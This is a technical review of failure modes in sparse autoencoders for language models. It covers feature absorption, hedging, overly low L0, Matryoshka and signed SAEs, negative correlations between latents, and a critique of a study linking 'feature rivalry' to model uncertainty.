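To study real language models, Chanin and colleagues used a concept with known correct answers, a token's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan" and its first letter T, and then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder direction matched it best. They tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none did as well as the classifiers. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many tokens. In those with a high L0, they missed fewer tokens but fired on more wrong ones.

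One latent at layer 3 seemed to track words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of them but not on "short", although the classifier and the model both identified that word's first letter. Another latent fired on variants of "short". Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's value, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

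To see whether the model used this component, the researchers set the "short" latent to zero and ran the rest of the model. The model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters fell by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

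The model therefore uses the S component of the "short" latent. It is less certain that the SAE merged two separate features, because the model's own directions for "short" and "starts with S" might overlap. In Prieto and colleagues' toy networks, features that occurred together often had overlapping directions. The toy SAE experiments avoid this uncertainty because the researchers chose perpendicular features.

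To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues look for tokens that the classifier gets right but on which all of the letter's main latents are silent, including any split latents. They then estimate each active latent's effect on the model's answer. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is

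$$\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the classifier correctly assigns to the letter}}$$

Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

These rates are probably too low. The measure misses tokens where several latents share the general feature or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to the position where the model gives its answer. Changing a latent at the original word no longer affects that answer, even if absorption continues.

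The first-letter experiments used SAEs that were already trained, so they don't show a general latent losing tokens to a specific one during training. The argument for gradual displacement comes from the loss calculation, in which each small increase in $\delta$ lowers the L1 penalty.

### Hedging in a dictionary that is too small

A smaller dictionary leaves fewer specific latents to absorb the general ones, but it can also leave two correlated features with only one latent between them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this latent often mixes the two features, which they call hedging. Unlike absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty, hedging results from reconstruction error.

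Take the bird and crane features again, but with a single latent whose encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1. Let the bird feature occur alone on 30% of inputs and both features on 10%, which is one of the cases they analyse. If the latent tracks only birds, it misses the crane component on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the direction by an angle $\theta$ towards the crane feature changes the error to

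$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The minimum is about 0.07, at an angle of 17 degrees. At that angle, the latent reconstructs cranes much better and other birds slightly worse. Its cosine with the crane feature is 0.29, although a latent for birds alone would be easier to interpret.

A single latent can mix two features even when they don't form a hierarchy. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this. A strong enough penalty prevented the mixing when the correlation was positive. An SAE with two latents learned the correct features in both cases.

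Nobody knows all the features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues used an indirect test for hedging. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Absorption of a new, more specific feature would mainly change the old latent's encoder, so this test helps distinguish hedging from absorption.

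Hedging appeared in every SAE tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much stronger in those with 4,096 or fewer. A separate test added one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, as one would expect if it had been covering for the missing feature.

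### What happens when L0 is too low?

Even a dictionary with enough latents mixes features if too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, each on 40% of the time, so an average of two were on at once. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When another SAE was started from the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. Its latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of feature 0, but none of one another's features.

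When the correlations were negative, the same four latents took on a negative part of feature 0. Without correlation, the latents didn't mix features. Stronger correlations and a lower L0 both made the mixing worse, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

Reconstruction error explains this too. In a larger toy model, an average of 11 of the 50 features were on. With an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. An incorrect dictionary can therefore look better when dictionaries are compared by reconstruction error at a given L0, as they usually are. Every latent was affected with an L0 of 5, whereas many were still correct with an L0 of 18. Many latents were also incorrect when training started with a low L0 and gradually raised it to 11, but starting too high and lowering it to 11 worked.

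The three effects have different causes and get worse in different conditions:

| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the SAE gains | A lower sparsity cost | Better reconstruction with too few latents | Better reconstruction with too few active latents |
| Relation between features | One nearly always comes with the other | Positive or negative correlation | Positive or negative correlation |
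| Effect on a latent | Weak or silent when the more specific feature is present | Mixes in part of a feature that has no latent | Mixes in parts of other features |
| Gets worse with | More latents, lower L0 | Fewer latents | L0 further below the true value |

Negative mixing matters especially for competition because many pairs of concepts rarely occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the "Harry Potter" concept because texts about one seldom mention the other.

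The correct L0 is not known for real models, so the evidence from them is less direct. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average overlap between decoder directions rose sharply at low L0, as in the toy models. Across more than 100 tasks, the latents detected concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

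That conclusion is plausible but depends on the test. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, individual latents worked best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those experiments used different SAEs and only one latent per letter. There may also be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, the distribution of inputs along the decoder directions suggested that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed.

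### Can a strong feature keep a weak one out?

Some features get hardly any latents even when the dictionary is large. Makelov and colleagues found this in one attention head of GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The head's activations encoded both the name the model should predict and the repeated name, and removing either changed the model's answer by a similar amount. With the best L1 setting, 81% to 85% of the names to be predicted had a latent that matched them reasonably well (an F1 score of at least 0.5), compared with only 5% to 10% of the repeated names. Increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 latents made little difference.

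The features for the repeated names were slightly weaker, so the researchers gradually removed the stronger features for the other names from the activations. As they did, more of the repeated names got their own latents. This is better evidence of competition for places in the dictionary than a comparison of finished SAEs, because the weaker features stayed the same and only the stronger ones changed. The experiment covered a single attention head and SAEs trained on one kind of sentence, although Makelov and colleagues reproduced a similar effect in a toy model.

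### How much do Matryoshka SAEs help?

Changing the number of latents or the L0 can't solve all these problems. Using fewer latents reduces absorption but increases hedging. Raising the L0 also reduces absorption, but it can make latents fire on unrelated tokens. Tying the encoder to the decoder rules out the solution in the bird and crane example, because that solution requires the bird latent to use different directions for detecting and reconstructing. But tied SAEs still hedge, and in Costa and Tolooshams's comparison, tying made a TopK SAE's reconstructions worse.

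Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address absorption more directly. Training requires several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_m \beta_m\,|x - \hat{x}_m|^2$$

with every weight $\beta_m$ equal to 1 in the standard version. General concepts tend to end up in the smallest part because they help with the most inputs.

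Suppose the smallest part contains only the bird latent. On text about a crane, the input is $f_1 + f_2$, with a squared length of 2. The error is 1 if the bird latent fires fully and 2 if it is silent. With a small L1 penalty, that extra error outweighs the reduction in penalty from absorption. But the smallest part is a very small dictionary, which leads to hedging, where the bird latent lowers its error by taking on some of the crane direction.

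Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore propose giving the smaller parts of the dictionary less weight in the training loss so that the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the smallest part gave almost perfect latents. A weight of zero produced absorption, and a very large weight produced hedging.

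The researchers trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested parts ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents. SAEs that gave each part three quarters of the weight of the next larger part did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including concept detection and splitting, and their absorption score remained good. But higher weights for the smaller parts did better on a test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They don't expect one set of weights to balance every pair of features.

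Less absorption also doesn't guarantee better latents overall. In Vafaii and colleagues' comparison on Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as ordinary BatchTopK SAEs.

### A silent latent can look inhibited

Absorption can make two features that occur together look mutually exclusive. In the example with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, the bird and crane features have a correlation of about +0.40. After full absorption, their latents never fire together and have a correlation of −0.11. Someone who saw only the SAE's activations could conclude that the crane feature suppresses the bird feature.

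Steering can also confuse matters, because the result depends on which direction one adds. On text about a bird other than a crane, the bird latent has a score of 1. Adding the crane feature's own direction, $f_2$, lowers that score to 0 because the bird latent's encoder subtracts it, while adding the crane latent's decoder direction, $f_1 + f_2$, leaves the score at 1. Neither addition weakens the bird feature in the activation vector.

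Negative mixing can have a similar effect on unrelated features. Suppose the bird and machine features are perpendicular, and a bird latent's encoder direction is 0.98 times the bird feature minus 0.2 times the machine feature. If the bird feature has strength 0.8 and the machine feature has strength 5, the latent's score is $0.78 - 1 = -0.22$, so it does not activate even though the bird feature is present. If the decoder has the same negative component, steering with the latent also lowers the machine feature directly.

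One can check for these effects by measuring the general feature without relying on its latent. A linear classifier trained on the raw activations gives a direction $q$ for the feature. Chanin and colleagues suggest measuring how much latents contribute along that direction, as a share of the amount in the activation vector. For all the active latents together, leaving out the decoder bias, that share is

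$$\frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot q)}{x \cdot q}$$

For the fully absorbed bird feature, $q = f_1$. The bird latent contributes 0 and the crane latent contributes 1, so the share is 1 and nothing is missing from the reconstruction.

Removing the specific latent's contribution from the model's activations can distinguish inhibition from absorption. If the specific feature inhibited the general one, removing it should make the general feature stronger in later layers. With absorption, removing it also removes the general feature. Consistent with absorption, removing the specific latent for "short" made the model much less confident that the word starts with S.

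## Why are some latents almost never active together?

Absorption can keep two latents from being active together even when their features co-occur. Many other pairs are rarely active together for simpler reasons. Writers may seldom use the two concepts together, or the SAE may use two latents for opposite ends of a single quantity. Both cases produce negative correlations without any suppression.

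### How negative can the correlation be?

The covariance of two latents' activations is

$$\mathrm{cov}(z_1, z_2) = \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2] - \mathbb{E}[z_1]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2]$$

The covariance of two latents is the mean of the product of their activations minus the product of their mean activations. Activations are never negative, so the first term is at least zero, and it equals zero if the latents never activate together. The covariance is then minus the product of the two means, the lowest value possible for those means. The effective interference of such a pair is also zero, because it is proportional to the first term.

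Suppose each latent is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at the same strength $m$. Each then has mean $pm$ and variance $p(1-p)m^2$, so the correlation of a perfectly exclusive pair is

$$\frac{-p^2m^2}{p(1-p)m^2} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of tokens on which each latent is active | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 |
| 1% | −0.01 |
| 10% | −0.11 |
| 30% | −0.43 |
| 50% | −1 |

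In an SAE with 16,384 latents and 40 active per token, the average latent is active on about 0.24% of tokens. Two such latents can't have a correlation below about −0.002, even if they never activate together. For the correlation to reach −0.3, two equally active latents would each have to be active on at least 23% of tokens.

The limit is even closer to zero if the latents' strengths vary. If $c$ is the standard deviation of each latent's strength divided by its mean, both measured over the tokens where it is active, the lowest possible correlation is $-p/(1+c^2-p)$. With $p = 0.3$ and $c = 1$, the limit is −0.18 instead of −0.43. The limit also stays close to zero if only one of the latents is frequent. If one on-off latent is active on 30% of tokens and another on 1%, their correlation can't go below −0.07.

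A list of the most negative correlations will therefore leave out nearly all exclusive pairs of rare latents. One can find these pairs by comparing how often two latents are active together with how often they would be by chance. Two independent latents that are each active on 1% of tokens should coincide about 100 times in a million tokens, so if they never did, that would be strong evidence of exclusion. If chance alone would produce three coincidences, there is still a 5% probability of seeing none. For two latents that are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, an expected count of three requires $3/p^2$ tokens, which is 30,000 at a frequency of 1% but 300 million at 0.01%. In practice, the test needs more text than this because neighbouring tokens tend to share a topic and because an SAE of this size has 134 million pairs to test.

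The way an SAE selects its latents also affects the count. With BatchTopK's ranking, the count would depend on which tokens share a batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by giving each latent its own fixed threshold, chosen using 5 million tokens to keep the latent about as active as it was under the ranking. TopK itself creates a slight negative correlation between latents, because each latent that becomes active displaces another. For $n$ equally frequent latents, the average correlation is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.00006 with 16,384 latents. That is far too small to explain a strong negative correlation between two latents, though latents that often rank near the cutoff may be affected more.

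### When concepts exclude each other in text

Two latents may almost never be active together because they represent concepts that exclude each other by definition, such as mammal and fish, or proper noun and preposition. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes such a pair in layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on words that carry much of a text's meaning, and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". Many frequently active latents in the early layers follow similar divisions. Knowing only whether a token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicted their activity fairly well, with a score of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

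An SAE can represent mutually exclusive categories without distorting them. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that a dictionary must meet for no small change to improve its training loss. He assumes an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best activations. Exclusive categories meet these conditions if their directions are perpendicular. They also meet them with directions at any angle if each category is absent from at least half the inputs.

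The training objective can also create mutually exclusive latents from concepts that overlap. Dorrell shows that a dictionary isn't optimal if one of its latents activates only when another does, so an optimal dictionary can't have both a "crane" latent and a "bird" latent that activates for every bird. This constraint is one cause of feature splitting.

This splitting continues as the dictionary grows. If decoder directions have length 1, the total activation needed to reconstruct a vector exactly is at least the vector's length, and a single latent pointing in the vector's direction reaches that minimum. An L1 penalty therefore favours one specialised latent over several general ones. Dorrell finds that in an extremely wide dictionary, every direction in the data gets its own latent. Only one latent would then be active on each input, making all the latents mutually exclusive. No real SAE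 is that wide, but wider SAEs should contain more mutually exclusive latents even if the language model stays the same.

SAEs split continuous concepts in a similar way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves and surfaces. An SAE can cover such a curve with several latents that each respond to one stretch of it. They call this tiling. One latent might fire on cold temperatures, another on mild and a third on hot. Latents for neighbouring stretches may fire together, but those for distant stretches exclude each other because a given temperature has only one value.

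These latents represent parts of a single concept rather than competing with one another. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the model's activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", its predictions changed smoothly. In practice, the SAEs often mixed latents that tiled a curve with latents that responded to large parts of it, which made the concept hard to understand from individual latents.

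To find groups of latents that belong to one curve, they fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. If $s_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, one can write the probability of a pattern of active latents as

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. A negative coupling $J_{ij}$ means that latents $i$ and $j$ occur together less often than their frequencies and their couplings to other latents would predict. With just two latents, the coupling is

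$$J_{12} = \log \frac{P(\text{both})\,P(\text{neither})}{P(\text{only 1})\,P(\text{only 2})}$$

Unlike a correlation, the coupling can be strongly negative for rare latents. Suppose two latents are active together a tenth as often as they would be by chance. If each is active on 30% of tokens, their correlation is −0.39 and their coupling is −3.1. If each is active on 1%, the correlation shrinks to −0.009, while the coupling is still −2.3.

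In a test on artificial data with known curves, the groups of strongly coupled latents matched those curves. On Llama, the method recovered curves that were already known and suggested new ones. But the couplings only describe which latents occur together. A strong negative coupling between latents for hot and cold doesn't mean that either one affects the other. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that latents with mixed meanings make the method unreliable.

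### Two latents for one quantity

The most negative correlations may come from one quantity that needs two latents because latent activations can't be negative. Suppose a model stores a number $t$ along a direction $d$, with positive values for "pressure too high" and negative values for "pressure too low". An ordinary SAE can represent this with one latent for $\max(t, 0)$ and direction $d$, and another for $\max(-t, 0)$ and direction $-d$. The two latents are never active together. If $t$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, their correlation is $-1/(\pi - 1)$, about −0.47, and the correlation between their on-off states is −1.

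The quantity doesn't need to have two natural sides. Suppose $t$ varies evenly from 0 to 1, like a token's relative position in its sentence. A single latent that measures $t$ from 0 has an average activation of 1/2. The SAE can instead set its decoder bias to the middle of the range and use one latent for tokens in the first half of a sentence and another for tokens in the second half. Their total activation then averages 1/4, which halves the L1 penalty.

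More generally, if the penalty is small, the bias is best placed at the median of $t$, because the median minimises the average distance to the values. If a quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. If it is above its minimum on more than half of the tokens, it splits into a pair of latents. Dorrell also traces opposite pairs to the training objective, using data that vary along a single direction.

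Sun and colleagues found such pairs throughout the dense latents they studied, meaning latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They measured how close a latent comes to having an exact opposite with an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If two latents' encoder directions have a cosine of −0.96 with each other, and so do their decoder directions, the score is 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers checked that the high scores came from latents with opposite directions.

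In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the score rose with frequency, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Neither design has an L1 penalty, so the reduced L1 penalty in the sentence example can't be the whole explanation. But both designs limit the number of active latents, and an opposite pair can also help keep that number low. If most values of a quantity lie near the middle of its range, the SAE can leave both latents off for those values with little error.

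Two on-off latents of equal frequency can reach a correlation of −0.43 only if each is active on at least 30% of tokens, and most latents that frequent have an almost exact opposite. Anyone looking for competing features among the most negative correlations in a dictionary is therefore likely to find many pairs that represent a single direction. Comparing decoder directions is a quick way to identify these pairs.

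The dense directions come from the language model. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from Gemma's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, whereas removing the subspace of an equal number of less frequent latents made little difference. In this layer, the two latents of one opposite pair described a single quantity that closely tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token.

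Other opposite pairs are harder to interpret because their meaning seems to depend on the document. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the model used these directions, Sun and colleagues removed the pair's subspace and then added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A language model judged which of the two topics the continuation resembled. For the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same document, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other documents.

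This steering works both ways, but it doesn't show that one topic suppresses the other. The two topics lie at opposite ends of one direction, so adding one subtracts from the other. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are mixtures of several sparser features.

### What if one latent can be positive or negative?

If opposite pairs exist only because activations can't be negative, allowing negative activations should make the pairs unnecessary. *AbsTopK* (2025) does this by keeping the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In tests on four language models, it outperformed TopK and JumpReLU on a set of seven probing and steering tasks. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the advantage as doubling the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters.

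Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, modified the Gated SAE so that its latents can take negative as well as positive values. Each latent computes the projection of the activation vector on its decoder direction. The latent is positive if the projection is far enough above zero, negative if it is far enough below, and zero otherwise.

The first test used artificial data with 128 two-sided axes in 512 dimensions. An SAE with 128 signed latents had the same reconstruction error as one with 256 ordinary gated latents. An SAE with only 128 ordinary latents had about 30% more error and largely failed to represent the negative sides. Signed latents can therefore halve the dictionary size if the data consist of two-sided axes.

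For real activations, they trained SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream at a middle layer of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B. The table compares an SAE with 16,384 signed latents to Gated SAEs with the same number of latents or twice as many, all at an L0 of 64. The differences are in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Activations | Variance explained, against twice the latents | Dead latents, against twice the latents | Variance explained, against equal latents | Dead latents, against equal latents |
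|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +1.6 | −73.5 | +1.7 | −47.6 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.8 | −34.9 | −0.8 | −26.2 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.05 | −54.3 | +0.01 | −1.9 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +2.2 | −82.0 | +1.3 | −51.8 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.7 | −62.2 | −0.6 | −56.8 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.1 | −41.3 | −0.2 | +10.2 |

The signed SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as a Gated SAE twice its size, and somewhat better for the MLPs. It also had a lower share of dead latents, partly because its dictionary was smaller. In the residual streams, its share was barely lower than that of a Gated SAE of equal size, or was higher. A signed latent is also less likely to be dead because it can be active with either sign.

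With 32,768 signed latents, the SAE's reconstruction collapsed during training on SmolLM3's residual stream, explaining none of the variance at an L0 of 64. The collapse began within a few steps of when the activation thresholds started to change, and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented it. The smaller SAE in the table used these resets on the residual stream, so its stability may have nothing to do with its size.

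### Do the two signs have opposite meanings?

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the positive and negative sides of a latent form a meaningful axis. Wieciech and colleagues tested for such an axis in 150 signed latents that used both sides. They gave two language models 12 unlabeled text snippets for each side and had them classify the relation between the sides. The models agreed on 135 latents and found a clear opposition in only two of them (1.5%). They classified the two sides as unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same rate as for randomly paired sides from different latents (65%).

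Other ways of pairing gave similar results. The judges found the two sides unrelated for 59% of AbsTopK latents, and for 63% of the pairs that Wieciech and colleagues made from ordinary latents whose directions were nearly opposite. The test has limits, since the judges agreed only moderately and both could at least partly interpret the two sides for just 36% of the latents. They did recognise all four obvious oppositions included as a check. One genuine axis separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

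Features can have opposite directions without having opposite meanings. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that simply never occurred together often had opposite directions. If a language model represented the two senses of "crane" this way, one signed latent could be positive for the bird and negative for the machine.

Wieciech and colleagues calculate how much is lost when two features that are not exact opposites share a direction. If the features are equally common, are never active together and have a cosine of $c \le 0$, the best shared direction misses a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of their squared length. This fraction is zero for exact opposites, a quarter at a cosine of −0.5 and half for perpendicular features. An SAE with a small dictionary may still use a shared direction despite this loss, because doing so saves a latent.

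Sharing one latent between two opposite features also becomes less reliable when several features are active at once. In a toy test with 16 opposite pairs in a plane, single latents represented fewer than 5% of the pairs correctly once two or more pairs were active together. Wieciech and colleagues therefore don't claim that one latent per pair works at realistic levels of superposition.

The two sides rarely had opposite meanings, but they had opposite effects on the model. The researchers set each signed latent to strongly positive and strongly negative values and compared how the next-token log-probabilities changed. Their score is 1 if the two changes are exact opposites and −1 if they are the same. Signed latents averaged 0.83, and the effect grew steadily with the size of the change to the latent. AbsTopK latents scored about the same. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49,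 because pushing the activations either way disrupted the predictions similarly.

Matched pairs of ordinary latents scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so they did not work as two ends of one control. Two latents could still represent a single axis if their decoder directions were exact opposites. Raising one would then change the activation vector exactly as lowering a signed latent does, and equal changes would give the same scores. The matched pairs must therefore have differed from the signed latents in some other way, most likely in that their directions were only roughly opposite. Sun and colleagues' dense pairs, with scores above 0.9, come much closer to being a single axis.

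## Do rival latents show that a model is uncertain?

Negative correlations between latents have many ordinary causes, but *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* suggests that they can also reflect a model's uncertainty. Its author, the independent researcher Harshavardhan, proposes that an uncertain model activates several concepts that suppress one another, while a confident model settles on one group of concepts. Negative correlations should then be stronger on questions that the model is unsure about. The study reports three experiments in support of this idea, but each result has simpler explanations that the study doesn't rule out.

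### How the study measures rivalry

Harshavardhan tested Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered each question 20 times with random sampling. If $p(w)$ is the share of answers that begin with the word $w$, the question's entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 20}\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

The entropy is 0 if all the answers begin with the same word and 1 if each begins with a different word. The study compares 200 questions with an entropy above 0.7 to 200 with one below 0.5. Eight equally common first words would give an entropy of about 0.7, and four or five would give about 0.5, so the model's answers could vary a good deal even in the low-entropy group.

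The entropy of the first word is also a rough measure of how much the answers vary. It is zero if the model always begins by repeating the name in the question, even when the rest of the answer varies, and it can be above zero when the answer is always the same, as when the model sometimes writes "Paris" and sometimes "The capital is Paris".

Harshavardhan took the activation vector at the last token of each question, at every second layer from 0 to 24, and encoded it using a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. Harshavardhan then sampled 300 of the latents with a mean activation above 0.01 and calculated the correlation between each of the 44,850 possible pairs across the questions in a group. The group's rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry.

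The high-entropy questions had the more negative score at most layers. In a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the correlations in the two groups, the groups differed significantly at only two of the 13 layers, layer 0 ($p = 5.3 \times 10^{-26}$) and layer 12 ($p = 5.8 \times 10^{-5}$).

### How strong is the evidence for a difference?

The p-values overstate the evidence because the test assumes that the correlations are independent, but all 44,850 correlations in a group come from the same 300 latents and 200 questions. Each latent appears in 299 correlations, and a few unusual questions could shift thousands of correlations at once.

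Even at face value, the differences are tiny. With 44,850 correlations in each group, the p-values imply that a random correlation from the high-entropy group is lower than a random one from the low-entropy group about 52% of the time at layer 0 and just under 51% of the time at layer 12. If the groups didn't differ, it would be 50%.

A permutation test would avoid the false assumption that the correlations within a layer are independent. It would shuffle the 400 questions between the two groups many times, recalculate the difference in rivalry each time, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. Harshavardhan mentions a correction for testing 13 layers, but that doesn't address the dependence within each layer.

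The Mann–Whitney test also compares the whole range of correlations, while the rivalry score describes only the most negative ones. The gap in rivalry scores was largest at layer 10, where the test showed no significant difference.

The scores are hard to interpret because unrelated latents also produce negative correlations by chance. Over 200 questions, the correlation between two unrelated latents has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the latents are active often enough for the correlations to follow a roughly normal distribution, the 5th percentile will be near −0.12 even if no latents compete. Both groups have 200 questions, so this noise doesn't favour either, but a score near −0.12 is not evidence of competition.

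The limit on negative correlations keeps the score closer to zero for rare latents. A group of questions could therefore get a more negative score simply because its latents are active more often.

### Do the groups contain the same kinds of question?

Both groups come from PopQA, which Harshavardhan says keeps the subject, format and type of answer constant. This is better than comparing two datasets, but PopQA contains several kinds of question, such as those about a person's occupation or a country's capital. Harshavardhan doesn't report balancing these between the groups.

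The mix of questions can change the rivalry score on its own. Suppose one group is half occupation questions and half capital questions, and the SAE has an on-off latent for each kind. The two latents have a correlation of −1, even though neither suppresses the other. If the other group has 16 equally common kinds of question, including these two, the same latents have a correlation of −0.07.

High-entropy questions may also be about more obscure people and places, and Gemma 2 models have latents that track whether the model recognises an entity. A fairer comparison would match the two groups on question type and how well known the subject is.

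### What does layer 0 measure?

Harshavardhan concludes from the layer 0 result that the model's embeddings already contain competition between features, before any attention or MLP has run. But Gemma Scope's layer 0 SAE reads the residual stream after the first transformer block's attention and MLP, not the embeddings. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give this position in *Gemma Scope*, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists the same one.

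If the study did use the embeddings, it applied the SAE to the wrong kind of vector. It would also have had little to correlate, because an activation vector depends only on its own token before attention. All questions ending with the same token, such as a question mark, would have identical vectors. The study therefore probably used vectors from the end of the first block.

By then, attention has brought in information from the other tokens only once, so a difference between the groups at this stage more likely reflects the words in the questions than competition between possible answers.

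The study's formula also omits Gemma Scope's JumpReLU thresholds and uses a plain ReLU instead. The formula may just be a simplification, since the software library the study used can apply the thresholds itself. But if the analysis also omitted them, many latents with small positive scores were counted as active when they should have been off, which could make rivalry look stronger in both groups.

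The study applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned version, but this mismatch is unlikely to be its main problem. When Lieberum and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer on Gemma 2 9B, inserting the base model's SAEs harmed the instruction-tuned model's predictions only slightly more than inserting SAEs trained on that model. The results were less favourable when they measured reconstruction error.

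### Does steering show that rival latents compete?

The second experiment tests whether rival latents affect the model's output. Harshavardhan took the 20 most strongly rival pairs at layer 10 and calculated the direction from one latent to the other:

$$v = \frac{d_A - d_B}{|d_A - d_B|}$$

For each pair, the study added a multiple of this direction at the last token of each of 50 high-entropy questions and counted how often the output changed. At a multiple of 5, the output changed for 20% of questions on average, compared with 14% for a random direction. The rival direction changed more outputs than the random one in 15 of the 20 pairs at a multiple of 5 and in 14 pairs at a multiple of 10. Its advantage was weaker at a multiple of 20.

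The average advantage at the lowest strength is three questions out of 50. If the 20 comparisons were independent and neither direction had an advantage, the rival direction would win at least 15 of them about 2% of the time and at least 14 about 6%. The comparisons may not be independent, since several pairs can include the same latent. The random baseline is also less stable than the study suggests, because averaging ten random directions and rescaling the result to length 1 produces another random direction.

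The added vectors were small. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives an average activation vector length of 149 for ordinary text at layer 12. If vectors at layer 10 have a similar length, a multiple of 5 changes them by about 3%. When the output changed, the model was probably already close to choosing a different word.

Using random directions as the control is a more serious problem. An SAE learns its decoder directions by reconstructing the model's activations, so these directions are more likely than random ones to affect later layers. The difference between any two decoder directions might therefore change more outputs than a random direction, whether or not the latents are rivals. A better control would use pairs of latents that have similar activity and decoder overlap to the rival pairs but no negative correlation.

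Some of the 20 pairs may just be opposite latents for a single quantity. If $d_B = -d_A$, then $v = d_A$, and the experiment only moves the model along one direction.

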